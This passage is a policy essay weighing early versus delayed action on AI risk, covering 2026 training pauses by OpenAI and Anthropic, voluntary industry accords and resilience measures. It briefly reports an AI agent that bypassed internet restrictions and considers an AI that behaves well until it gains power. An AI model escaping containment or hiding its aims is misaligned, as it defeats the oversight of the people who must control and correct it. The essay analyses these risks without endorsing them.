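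Cautious companies don't always lose out to competitors, however. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. When an AI agent breaks into a particular company's systems, the cause of the harm is easier to show, as it is with a car crash. But if people slowly handed over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, it might be as hard to say who was responsible as it is with social media.

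AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
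|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Remaining training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
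| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

All these pauses came after the companies' own systems had misbehaved, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They were also short. If AI's abilities double every four months, stopping all work for two weeks delays them by about 12 per cent of one doubling, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. OpenAI released a new model in November, which suggests that the later restrictions didn't delay its products for long either.

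The pauses complicate the account that Swoboda and colleagues based on events in 2023, because companies that had ignored an outside request to stop did so for their own reasons once something went wrong. This supports Hanson's view that people deal with a problem when it takes a concrete form, but it is much less reassuring about a danger whose first concrete form might be a catastrophe.

In April, before any such harm had occurred, Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking skills. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic first gave it only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could develop and share defences. In June, worried about AI that rewrites its own code, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. The April delay shows that a company can act on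 a test result without waiting for an attack, at least when it can still sell the product to large customers.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

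It makes sense that the companies started with evaluators, since accepting them gives up much less of their lead than slowing down would. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up shows how much the company would have to change to slow down. It doesn't show that Amodei broke his word, because most of the year it covers came before his essay. Redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's report would also be a problem for embedded evaluators.

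On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might improve the chance of a warning, but the accord doesn't require anyone to stop if one comes. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

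Four days earlier the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is more cooperation than Tyler Cowen expected when he argued for going ahead. If either country promptly reported a serious accident, the other would get a warning it might otherwise have missed. But neither country has agreed to limit what it builds.

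### Defences that are useful anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should concentrate on resilience, preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to be like. They argue that compromise between the two sides won't work because some measures against one danger increase another. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, they can monitor those companies more easily, which might help contain a superintelligence. But this restriction would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everything built on it.

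"AI as Normal Technology" sorts measures for resilience into four groups and calls the first three "no regret" policies because they help under any forecast. The first group strengthens society generally, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds up what good policy depends on, such as technical experts in government, transparency from AI developers and research on risks. The third provides more direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better cybersecurity.

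In the decision example, this mainly reduces the cost of acting now. A hospital that repairs its software is also safer from ordinary criminals, so the work may be worth its cost even if AGI never comes. Some of these measures also raise w, the chance of a warning. With a 5 per cent risk, raising w by ten percentage points reduces the expected loss from waiting by two units. Hanson has a good reason to want incident reports and early warning systems now, since his plan depends on people seeing trouble in time.

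Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in 2026. For years, automated programs that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws. Defenders have gained more from these programs than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. The change still caused harm, and at one time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. To guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

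Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and it was possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restriction delays the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. But a few months can help people who use them to repair their systems, which was the point of delaying Mythos, so restriction and resilience can work together.

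The fourth group of resilience measures is the first that isn't safe under every forecast. It includes releasing open models, encouraging competition and spreading regulation among many bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend the measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course on open models may be impossible, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology asked for policies that would help even if the risk was high, and releasing open models doesn't meet that standard.

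Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the danger to get that far. They think that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This argument is good for a machine that openly misunderstands instructions, but weaker for one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that problem as one for engineers, who can examine a system from the inside. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. If companies adopt it faster than hospitals and power stations can improve their defences, resilience may also come too late.

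Resilience has its own political problems. It needs money, new laws and coordination among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at such coordination. A president can restrict a few companies far more quickly. So although resilience is the policy that requires the least knowledge about AGI, governments may not be competent enough to carry it out.

### One attempt, and the price of acting too early

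The case for acting early is strongest if humanity could not recover from the first serious failure. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. They also see reason to doubt that experts would recognise the danger in time, because Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and Yann LeCun judge it so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

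Hanson accepts this reasoning. He told AI Impacts that if AGI appeared suddenly and nobody could influence it afterwards, people could act only beforehand, and would have to start now because they wouldn't know the date. He thinks such a sudden arrival is possible but that others overestimate its probability. In the decision example, w would be close to zero.

The failures of 2026 allowed second attempts, so the claim that there is only one chance can't apply to every dangerous system. It applies to a system that could keep control once it had it, and nobody knows how far today's agents are from that. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* concludes that the odds of getting AGI right the first time are too low, and that people should agree to hold off on building it, at least for now. People can follow that advice without knowing what AGI will be like, but only if everyone who could build it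 cooperates.

If AGI is far off, some kinds of early action could be harmful. In the Overcoming Bias post *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average suffered for it. One commenter gives nuclear energy as the classic example, though another comment objects that "blocked" is too strong because many countries run dozens of reactors. A more serious objection in the comments is that Hanson's cases are regional, so we can compare a region that blocked a change with others that went ahead. A global pause would leave no such region for comparison, so it would be harder to detect if the pause were a mistake.

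Toby Ord writes in Forethought that American limits on chip exports might slow China down if transformative AI comes soon, but that by 2035 they may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. It later had to abandon most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

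Warnings that seem false also do damage. Hanson worried in 2019 that people who heard about the dangers of AI long before they became acute would learn to dismiss warnings as scaremongering and be less likely to listen when it mattered. In the decision example, that would lower w for everyone who had decided to wait.

A research programme or a system for reporting incidents costs fairly little if AGI doesn't arrive until 2066, and some of its results will be useful in the meantime. A halt to AI development that began in 2026 would have to last forty years to prevent AGI from arriving in 2066, and every year people would go without whatever medicines and other benefits the halted systems would have produced.
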